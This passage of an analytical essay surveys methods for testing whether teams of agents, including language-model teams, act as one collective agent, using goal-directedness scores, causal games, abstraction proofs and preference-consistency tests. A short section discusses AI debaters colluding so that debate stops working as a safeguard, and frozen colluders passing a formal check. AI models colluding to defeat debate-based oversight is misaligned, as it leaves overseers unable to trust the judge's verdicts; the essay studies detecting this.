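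For a group, the hard part is deciding what counts as full ability. Suppose a team of five fixes 30 bugs, random edits would fix 10, the members working alone fix a total of 50, and the same models fix 35 when a central planner assigns the work. The team's score is 20/40 = 0.5 if full ability is the members' combined total, and 20/25 = 0.8 if it is the planner's result. Using the combined total means that difficulty coordinating is mistaken for lack of effort. I would use the planner's result, and also test whether the agents can hand work to one another, because coordination is an ability too.

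False beliefs can also look like a lack of effort. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of this could be chance. Often more than one of the four directions leads towards the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right. Repeating the comparison with random maps would provide a baseline.

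A team has no single internal map, but its shared database could serve a similar purpose. If the database wrongly lists a proof as unfinished, agents that work on it may still be pursuing the team's goal. An analyst could score the team's actions against both the database and the real state of the work.

### Objections to scoring goals

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. The mouse might want cheese, or anything yellow. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal by experiment, but only under strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet. MEG measures how well a given goal predicts behaviour, so it doesn't require a unique answer, and several goals may tie. Changing the environment can break some of these ties, for example by offering the mouse a yellow block. But scores from one environment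 may not carry over to another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations.

A constant goal, which values every outcome equally, fits any behaviour, but Jørgensen and colleagues note that it makes no informative predictions. It always scores zero under MEG because every policy achieves the same utility and the most random policy is the uniform one.

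The opposite problem is a goal that is too specific, such as doing exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the target variable is the system's own actions. The parity pair shows a milder form of this problem. If its goal is to keep its pattern going, it scores 0.368 nats, which is the 0.531 bits of predictability we already knew about. For a team of AI agents, the target should therefore be an outcome, such as whether the software works, rather than the messages the agents send.

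Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing against measuring goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse searching a grid for cheese that isn't there. Every path is equally good, so a determined search looks the same as random wandering, and MEG scores both zero. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence of a goal, but it means a mouse can want cheese and still score zero. Putting cheese in the grid would solve the problem in this case.

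Their argument about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but there is always a more detailed goal to consider. Similarly, a team that completes a proof might want this proof, any proof, or only the checker's approval.

Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation doesn't work. The analyst can handle the loop with game theory, but must then make an assumption about whether the mice cooperate, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating both choices as one joint decision removes the loop, but it assumes that the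 mice are a unit, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system. They don't reject such scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. I think their argument is stronger for groups than for individuals, because the analyst also has to choose who the members are, what they jointly know and what counts as a group outcome. An analyst who asks only about total cheese would conclude that the strangers have a group goal and the lookouts don't.

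## Comparing a one-agent model with a many-agent model

The two mice in separate boxes scored well on a group goal only because each was good at getting its own cheese. An analyst can check for this by fitting two models to the same behaviour. One treats the group as a single agent with one goal, and the other gives each member its own goal. A group is a collective agent if the one-agent model predicts its joint behaviour well, and comparing the two models shows whether the group goal predicts anything that the members' own goals don't.

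### Two agents that confer

Suppose two agents talk before deciding who will inspect a remote site. Exactly one of them goes 90% of the time, each equally often. Both go 5% of the time, and neither goes the other 5%. The candidate group goal has a utility of 1 if exactly one agent goes and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting group model gives each of the two good outcomes a probability of 0.45 and each of the two bad ones 0.05, which are the true frequencies. The average log probability of the pair's choices is then

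0.9 ln 0.45 + 0.1 ln 0.05 = −1.018

Random guessing among four outcomes gives ln ¼ = −1.386, so the group goal predicts 0.368 nats better than chance. Each agent goes half the time, so giving each agent its own goal of going or staying at home predicts no better than chance.

| Pair | One group goal | Separate goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferring agents | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Unconnected mice | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 |

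The difference for the conferring agents is 0.531 bits (0.368 nats), which equals the mutual information between their choices. If an analyst can assign any utility to each of the four joint actions, the one-agent model can match any joint frequencies. Separate models that ignore the other agent can match only each agent's own frequencies, so they miss any dependence between the agents. With a freely chosen group goal, the comparison therefore measures only that dependence. Two agents that follow a shared coin flip (the first goes on heads, the second on tails) would produce the same difference if the second agent misread the coin 10% of the time.

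New data from the same situation can expose a goal that fitted the first log by chance, but separating these two explanations requires an intervention. Suppose the experimenter closes the first agent's road and tells both agents. The fitted group model makes a good outcome nine times as likely as a bad one, so it predicts that the second agent will now go 90% of the time, while the coin-flip rule still predicts 50%. If the agent goes in nine of ten such rounds, the results favour the group model by 3.68 nats, or odds of about 40 to 1.

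For a fair comparison, the many-agent model should also include the agents' messages. If the first agent announces its choice and the second wants exactly one of them at the site, the second agent's goal predicts its response to the announcement, and the many-agent model gains the same 0.368 nats. An analyst who leaves the messages out of the many-agent model will find collective agents wherever agents talk to each other.

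A complexity penalty can favor a one-agent model even when the agents don't interact. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts ½ ln n nats from a model's score for each fitted parameter, where n is the number of rounds. The one-agent model of the mice has one competence parameter and the many-agent model has two. If both fit equally well, the one-agent model scores 2.3 nats higher over 100 rounds, even though the mice have never met. If one mouse finds its cheese 80% of the time and the other 95%, separate models fit better by 0.055 nats a round, which is 5.5 nats over 100 rounds and enough to reverse the result. But the two models fit equally well again if the group goal puts more weight on the second mouse's cheese. A one-agent model whose group goal is only a weighted sum of separate goals is the many-agent model in another notation, so it shouldn't be preferred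 for being shorter.

### Hunters, cartels and a simulated group

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) makes such a comparison with three simulated hunters on a grid. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point, or at least two hunters can corner a stag and split 20 points. For each way of dividing the hunters into teams, the program plans each team's moves as if a single "team-agent" controlled all its members to maximize their total points. A hunter outside a team makes the best response to what it expects the others to do. The program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each arrangement is, based on how well it predicts the hunters' moves.

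The program could often identify a team from a single move. It could also revise its inference, as when a hunter who had seemed to be helping to corner a stag turned aside for a hare. Shum and colleagues showed the same nine scenes to 37 people, whose judgments about who was cooperating closely matched the program's. The program's predictions of the next move were also closer to people's than those of a model without joint planning. This is evidence that the method captures human intuitions about teams, but recovering teams whose membership is known would be a stronger result. The method also scales poorly, because the number of ways to divide agents into teams grows quickly with the number of agents.

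Economists have a similar problem with cartels, because firms that fix prices together act like one firm. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the firms may just have high costs. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) therefore compares models of firms' behaviour using instruments, which are outside sources of variation unrelated to the hidden costs. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) offers a simpler test, which predicts prices from product characteristics, once treating a suspected partner's products as a competitor's and once as the firm's own, and checks which version fits better. This test can mislead because competing firms also react to each other's products. It correctly favours competition only if a firm's price responds sufficiently less to the suspected partner's products than to its own.

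The same idea could work for AI agents. An experimenter could make one agent's tools more expensive and see whether the others save money as if the cost were theirs. Agents that merely watch each other may also react, so the experimenter would need to measure how large the response is.

Researchers can also fit a one-agent model without comparing it with a rival model. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated a group that repeatedly chose among three slot-machine arms, and estimated the group's model of its environment from its behaviour alone, as a psychologist might with a human subject. They say this works only if the group's observations and actions are clearly defined at each moment, the analyst has a suitable type of model, and the behaviour is informative enough to distinguish between versions of that model. The group's model was related to its members' models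 in a nontrivial way. Waade and colleagues built the group's boundary into the simulation, so their method describes a group agent that the analyst has already assumed exists.

### Causal games and the discovery of agents

A causal game makes the interventions in such tests precise. It is a diagram of decisions, utilities and chance events, with arrows for causal influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a **mechanism variable** for each variable in the diagram. The mechanism of a chance event is the set of probabilities that govern it, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow into a decision's mechanism means that the agent would choose a different policy if the world, or another agent's policy, were different. Standard causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another, but an agent's policy can depend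 on other mechanisms.

A **rationality relation** lists the policies that an agent might choose in each context. It can list more than one, because several may be equally good. Under best-response rationality, the list contains the policies with the highest expected utility given what everyone else does. A looser relation could include any policy within some margin of the best. If every agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the combinations of policies that satisfy every agent's relation are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

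The diagram also distinguishes two interventions that look alike. Closing the road and telling both agents changes a mechanism, and they can choose new policies. Stopping the first agent on its way without warning changes only one event. The second agent may then stay home even if it cares a lot about the site, so only the announced closure tests its goal.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse looking for cheese on ice. The mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing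 right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice becomes more slippery and the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability only 0.25, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that knows about the change should choose left.

The experimenter looks for agents by changing one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed and recording which ones respond. Further experiments remove a variable's effects to show why the mechanisms respond. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it wanted the position only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice has no effect on anything, it has no reason to adapt. The procedure labels variables that adapt because of their later effects as decisions, and the variables they ultimately adapt to as utilities.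 Decisions connected through the same utilities belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, the agents must always optimize, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas their own score varies by degree.

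The procedure finds two agents in the actor-critic algorithm because the actor adapts to the critic's ratings and the critic adapts to the rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser diagram with one reward-seeking agent is also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues provide the missing argument for this.

### When one agent is a valid summary of several

Jørgensen and colleagues rely on causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same answers about interventions. They extend this to games in three steps:

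1. Assign each variable in the simple model its own set of variables in the detailed model, with no overlaps. Some detailed variables may be left out.
2. Choose a rule τ that translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and a rule ω that translates interventions on detailed mechanisms into interventions on simple mechanisms.
3. Check that both routes lead to the same place for every intervention y that ω covers, including no intervention at all:

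P(τ(detailed outcome) | y) = P(simple outcome | ω(y))

If a game has several equilibria, each side of the comparison is a set of distributions, and the two sets must match. In a *strong* abstraction, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to something an experimenter could do in the detailed model.

A mechanism counts as an agent if the rationality relation always allows its policy for the given utility. Because a constant utility allows any policy, Jørgensen and colleagues also define a **non-trivial agent** as one whose behaviour differs between at least two contexts. This excludes a rock, but the change in behaviour doesn't have to serve the goal. Anything whose behaviour changes between contexts, for any reason, is still a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, so the analyst must also require an informative goal.

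These definitions can be used to prove that some groups are not agents. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction, the policies of all the candidate agent's parts are fixed whatever happens elsewhere, and the translation of what the candidate observes loses no information. Then the candidate is not a non-trivial agent, so combining parts that never adapt does not, under these conditions, produce an agent that does.

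The condition about lost information is necessary. For example, a machine might always open an umbrella in rain and never in snow. If the simple model records only "bad weather", and winters turn from snowy to rainy, the machine will open its umbrella more often in bad weather. It will seem to have adapted, although its rule hasn't changed.

For the actor-critic algorithm, the proof compares two formulas. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability s₀ and action 1 does so with probability s₁. The reward arrives with probability r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1. A perfectly accurate critic rates the two actions at

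q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ and q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁

and the actor takes the action with the higher rating. The simple model has no critic, only an agent that takes the action with the higher expected reward. Those expected rewards are the same two expressions, so the models choose the same action for every setting of the four probabilities. With s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, the values are 0.26 and 0.66, and both models choose action 1. If the experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the values become 0.74 and 0.34, and both switch to action 0.

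This resolves a puzzle about safety. A standard analysis of the detailed diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, but the whole system clearly does, as the one-agent diagram shows. The proof covers only a single step with a critic that is always right, and it doesn't cover interventions on the critic, which has no counterpart in the one-agent model. If someone tampered with the critic's ratings, the actor would follow them, but the one-agent model would wrongly predict that the actor still pursued the reward.

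### The same goal without a collective agent

Agents with identical goals do not always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a single utility, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can raise the utility by switching alone, so the pair can settle there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The abstraction fails because the two-agent model has two possible outcomes and the one-agent model has only one.

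Whether the one-agent model is valid depends on how the agents reason. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model is valid. Two groups whose members have the same goals and possible actions can therefore differ in whether they are collective agents.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure would treat this pair as one agent in either case, because both decisions respond to the same utility. They report this error for a human and a robot that share a utility, which violates one of their assumptions. If all the AI agents in a team receive the instruction "make the software work", the procedure would count the team as one agent, in effect because its members were given the same prompt.

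Repeated runs can provide evidence about which model fits better. Suppose a one-agent model that allows no mistakes predicts that the pair will always settle on the better outcome, while a many-agent model gives each outcome a probability of one half. Each independent run that reaches the better outcome favours the one-agent model by ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so ten such runs favour it by 6.93 nats. A single run that settles on the worse outcome refutes the one-agent model.

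### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well an approximate abstraction works in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The experimenters lowered many citizens' taste for pollution, a, by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then asked whether five countries, each with one utility of the same form, would predict the new pollution levels. In the country-level model, each country's equilibrium pollution is

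q = α/2 − δQ

Here α reflects the country's taste for pollution and δ its response to the world total. They estimated δ for most of the voting systems by changing preferences only in other countries, and trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's α from the changes in citizens' preferences. The table gives the average error on 500 new interventions, summed over the countries:

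| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then maximizes their total utility. That total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. The median result is more interesting because it was not guaranteed in advance.

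Neither figure shows that a one-agent model beats a many-agent model, because the baseline assumes that the interventions have no effect. Any model that learned roughly how taxes reduce pollution would beat it. The country model can also reproduce any pollution levels exactly by setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country, so the neural network could fit outcomes that no sensible agent would choose. The test would be stricter if it also compared the country model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any goals. Letting each country's α depend only on its own citizens would also make the test stricter, because the country's reaction to foreign pollution would then have to follow from its goal.

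The random-dictator result is ambiguous too. In each vote, one randomly chosen citizen per country decides, and the country then pursues that citizen's goal perfectly. The model fails because the network has no information about who was chosen, so Jørgensen and colleagues describe the poor score as a difficulty in learning the translation. The verdict that such a country is not an agent is defensible, because its goal changes from one vote to the next. But the error alone doesn't show whether a group has no goal or has one that is hard to predict. Jørgensen and colleagues fairly describe the simulation as a proof of concept.

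### Obstacles with language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues hope to apply their framework to teams of language-model agents, such as those in AI debate, where two models argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. Debate stops being a safeguard if the debaters collude, and they suggest that results like their impossibility proof could help to rule out collusion.

Frozen models make that difficult. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it stops adapting when training ends, but the policy and its training process together are one. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Two debaters might learn to collude during training. If their weights are then frozen and the model records everything they read, their policies are fixed and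 the proof applies. It would show that they are not a non-trivial collective agent even though they still collude. To be useful as a safety check, the analysis would have to include the training process.

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights, by reading that its situation has changed. Suppose a coding team learns from its shared database that the tests are now stricter, and writes more careful code. If the database is a variable in the causal game, each agent's policy, which maps what the agent reads to what it does, has stayed the same. If the analyst leaves the database out, the policies seem to adapt, and the team may qualify as an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the causal model includes. If a decision is missing, the variables it affects look like decisions, so a team that follows a coordinator omitted from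 the model may seem to decide for itself. If a utility is missing, its causes look like utilities, so passing the tests may seem to be the final goal of a team whose actual goal is to satisfy customers.

Real agents are also not perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a looser rationality relation can allow for this, but that it excludes less as it loosens. The conferring pair achieves an average utility of 0.9 out of 1, so it counts as rational if the analyst tolerates a shortfall of 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.5, two agents that flip separate coins would also count.

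The framework describes policies that have settled into an equilibrium, but agents that learn at the same time may cycle through strategies without settling. Jørgensen and colleagues borrow a simplification from empirical game theory, which treats each complete policy as a single move in a larger game. For language models, a policy could be a model with a particular prompt. If each of ten agents can have any of five prompts, there are 9,765,625 combinations to run. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each prompt matters, which leaves 1,001 combinations.

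A smaller experiment could adapt the closed road to two coding agents that share a repository. The experimenter withdraws one agent's permission to edit the repository and tells both agents. A model with a group goal predicts that the other agent will take over the unfinished work, while a model in which each agent only completes its own assignments predicts that the work will stay undone. If the other agent doesn't take over, the experimenter must still check that it read and believed the announcement, because an agent with the group goal would also leave the work undone if it didn't know that its partner had lost access.

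## Testing the group's choices for consistency

If a team is a single agent, one set of preferences should fit all its choices. Consistency tests check for this, and the analyst doesn't need to know the preferences in advance. Comparing a one-agent model with a many-agent model, by contrast, requires the analyst to specify a goal in each model.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An analyst can then give each option a number, its utility, so that preferred options have higher numbers.

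### Pairwise choices and voting cycles

The simplest test offers the team every pair of options, one pair at a time. Each choice should start from a fresh copy of the team, so the agents can't look up their earlier answers.

Even a fresh copy won't always give the same answer. Under *weak transitivity*, an option counts as preferred if the agent chooses it more than half the time (Sulis and Khan, *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, 2023). *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for the variation. A decision-maker may have one ranking and make errors, or have several rankings and use a different one each time. A group could switch between rankings simply because different members answer.

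Suppose three coding agents rank three jobs as follows:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix bugs | Write tests | Add a feature |
| 2 | Write tests | Add a feature | Fix bugs |
| 3 | Add a feature | Fix bugs | Write tests |

Every agent is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. If the agents vote on each pair, bugs beat tests by two votes to one, tests beat the feature by two to one, and the feature beats bugs by two to one. If they compare two jobs first and then put the winner against the third, the third job always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

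If a randomly chosen agent answers each question instead, the team makes each of these three choices in two-thirds of runs. The team still fails weak transitivity, but the sum of the three probabilities distinguishes this method from voting. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices (bugs over tests, tests over the feature, and the feature over bugs), so the probabilities from any fixed mixture of rankings add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 with a randomly chosen agent and to 3 with a vote.

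Most systems of language-model agents decide by majority vote, consensus or a judge's ruling, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). The review cites Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: the group follows any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and no single member always decides.

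The review concludes that no optimal decision process exists, a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A team needs a rule that works for the rankings its members actually have. If the options lie along a line and each member prefers options nearer its favourite, majority voting among an odd number of members never produces a cycle. The citizens in Jørgensen and colleagues' pollution simulation had such preferences, which helps explain why the median vote made countries behave almost like agents.

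A cycle also doesn't rule out a single agent, because one agent's preferences can be cyclic. Sulis and Khan give the example of someone choosing ice cream, where richer flavours taste better but cause more acid reflux. The eater goes by taste unless two flavours differ greatly in reflux, and then picks the milder one. The eater therefore prefers double-fudge chocolate to double chocolate, double chocolate to chocolate, and chocolate to pistachio, but prefers pistachio to double-fudge chocolate. Researchers disagree about how often people really have such preferences, and some attribute the apparent cycles to errors in method.

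We may learn just as little when a group passes the test, because random choices can be consistent by chance. With three options, an agent that flips a coin for each pair avoids a cycle 75% of the time. This falls to 12% with five options and 0.24% with seven. A committee is even harder to detect. If three unrelated agents each rank three options at random, their majority vote avoids a cycle 94% of the time.

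### Irrelevant options and the ant experiments

Another test is to add an unattractive option, or decoy, and check whether the group's preference between the original two options changes. The preference shouldn't change if the group values each option independently of the others, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt ran this test in 2009 on *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant that lives in colonies of 50 to 200. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the design. Nest A had a dark interior, which the ants like, but a wide entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split about equally between the two. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest similar to B but brighter still, which can make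 B look better by comparison. The decoys did not change the colonies' choices, although similar decoys sway honeybees and hummingbirds.

On its own, this is weak evidence of consistency, because 26 colonies are too few to detect a small effect. If we treat the choices with and without a decoy as separate samples of 26, the decoy would have had to change the choices of seven or eight colonies to produce a significant difference.

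Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, added the missing comparison by giving the same choice to isolated ants and intact colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on their experience of a decoy, but the colonies did not. Because the decoy affected single ants, the colonies were probably not consistent just because the test was too easy.

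Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony typically knows of only one nest, so it can't make a misleading comparison. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant rejects a nest and keeps searching or accepts it and recruits others. The model reproduces the colonies' choices even though no ant compares nests. For example, if scouts find all nests equally often and accept A and B equally often, adding a decoy reduces visits to A and B by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

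Colonies are not consistent in every respect. Recruitment is a form of positive feedback, since recruited ants recruit others. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change a group's preference. Sulis and Khan's simulated colonies of a related species made intransitive choices. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that a colony's preference between entrance size and darkness depends on the nests it has encountered, so experimenters also have to control for learning.

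The ant experiments are a good example of a group-level property that the members lack. They also show that simple mechanisms may be enough to make a group's choices consistent. A colony can pass the decoy test because each ant has limited information.

### Rewording

A team's preference should also stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes. The analyst has to separate the effect of such changes from ordinary variation between runs. If a team chooses option A over option B in 80% of runs under every wording, two runs agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether their wordings are the same or different. Disagreement is evidence of instability only if it is more common between runs with different wordings than between runs with the same wording.

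### Budget choices

Pairwise questions reveal one comparison at a time. A purchase reveals many, because the buyer turned down everything else it could afford. Suppose a team spends $100 a week on units of compute and human reviews:

| Week | Price of compute | Price of a review | Team buys | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 20 compute, 40 reviews | $95 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 35 compute, 30 reviews | $80 |

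In week 1, the team could have bought the week 2 bundle and had $5 left over. If the team always prefers more to less, it must prefer the week 1 bundle. But in week 2 it could have bought the week 1 bundle and had $20 left over, so it must also prefer the week 2 bundle, which means no single set of preferences fits both purchases.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. Write pᵢ for the prices in round i and xᵢ for the bundle bought, so that pᵢ·xᵢ is what the team spent. The bundle xᵢ is *directly revealed preferred* to xⱼ if

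pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ

and strictly so if the left side is larger. The analyst links these comparisons into chains. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, xⱼ is not strictly revealed preferred to xᵢ. As *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) explains, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the underlying theorem in 1967.

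Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. The analyst shrinks each of the team's budgets to a fraction e of its actual size and finds the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, once e drops below 0.95, the team could no longer have afforded the week 2 bundle in week 1. The index is therefore 0.95, as if the team had wasted 5% of its money.

That sounds close to perfect, but random choices can score higher. Suppose a buyer faces these two sets of prices equally often and spends a random share of each budget on compute, with all shares equally likely:

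| Rounds | Random buyers that satisfy GARP | Their average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.82 |
| 24 | 1.5% | 0.67 |

With two rounds, a violation requires the buyer to spend less than a third of its money on the cheaper good both times, which happens by chance in only one case in nine. The economist Stephen Bronars proposed random choices as a benchmark for such tests in 1987, and an analyst should always report how often random choices violate GARP. If relative prices never change and the buyer always spends its whole budget, no sequence of purchases can violate GARP, however many rounds there are.

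### Consistent groups that are not agents

A team can pass all these tests because one member makes the decisions. If a judge model writes the final answer and ignores nine advisers, the team is as consistent as the judge. This possibility is hard to dismiss because, by Arrow's theorem, any rule that always yields a consistent ranking and meets the other two conditions must give one member all the power.

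Members may also share a default, so a vote among ten copies of one model may only repeat what each would have chosen alone. Using models from different companies may not solve this, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities. A shared default can also depend on how the question is formatted. If every agent picks the first option and the analyst always lists options alphabetically, the team will rank them alphabetically, with no cycles.

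The problem of the two mice in separate boxes also arises in budget tests. Suppose two agents that have never met each spend $50. One always spends 80% of its money on compute and the other always spends 40%. Together they always spend 60% of their $100 on compute, as a single buyer with perfectly consistent preferences could. The pair therefore satisfies GARP at any prices, with an Afriat index of 1.

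Changing the team's members can reveal these cases. If replacing the judge changes the team's ranking but replacing an adviser doesn't, the judge determines the ranking. If one copy of the model, working alone, gives the same ranking as the team, the model alone is enough to explain the team's consistency.

### What researchers have found in single models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question offered two outcomes and required a choice. They asked it in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

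P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the agent picks x 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In randomly sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. Their choices were less consistent across question formats than within one. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

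A low cycle rate may partly reflect the analyst's choice of options, because agents choose more consistently when the options differ widely in value. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) estimates that choices become nearly random when two options differ in value by less than about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. Its formula for GPT-4 implies that three options spaced 0.15 apart would produce a cycle about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if they were spaced 0.6 apart.

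Budget tests have given high scores too. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. The average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. The tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives four models the same kind of task. In each of 25 rounds, a model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. If the rates vary widely, 25 rounds are enough to detect most buyers who choose at random.

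These results may not hold even for the individual members of a team. *Revealed Rationality* also describes a 2025 study by Wen, in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Many teams assign such roles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. The survey also points out that the classical theory assumes the choices come from a single agent, which is what a test on a team is supposed to establish.

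### An experiment on teams

All of these studies test one model at a time. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) comes closer to a group test because it compares deliberation among agents with a rule that averages their preferences. It also measures agreement separately from whether agents keep the priorities of their roles. This matters because agents in earlier simulated debates, which the paper cites, drifted from their assigned personas towards the model's default positions. Such drift could make a team more consistent while its members lose their differences.

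A direct test of a team's preferences could use three agents and seven options. The experimenter would privately give the agents the rankings 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, 3-4-5-6-7-1-2 and 5-6-7-1-2-3-4, which follow the same circular order from different starting points. Majority voting on these rankings produces cycles. For example, a majority prefers 1 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 1. If the team's choices after discussion are transitive, something other than a pairwise majority vote must have produced them.

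Seven options make 21 pairs. With both orders, two wordings and ten fresh runs of each, the experimenter needs 840 runs. Several comparisons would help to explain a consistent result:

- **Swapping the private rankings.** If the team always follows the ranking held by the agent that speaks last, that agent decides.
- **Removing the private rankings.** If the team's preferences stay the same, they come from the model's defaults.
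- **Giving one agent all three rankings.** If it reaches the same result alone, the team may only be applying a compromise that any copy of the model would choose.
- **Adding a decoy.** If the team's choice between two options changes, its ranking depends on what else is on offer.

The most interesting result would be a stable ranking that no member started with, that holds across all the rewordings and decoys, and that a single agent with the same information doesn't reproduce. The experimenter could then give the team a budget to spend on the same options and check whether its purchases follow that ranking.

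## What measurements on animal groups have shown

The decoy experiments on ant colonies were persuasive partly because the researchers also tested single ants. Researchers can run similar checks on other animal groups by filming every member, disturbing the group or removing an individual, and comparing what happens with what a measure led them to expect. In a simulated swarm, they also know the rules the members follow because they wrote them.

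### Information cascades in swarms and fish schools

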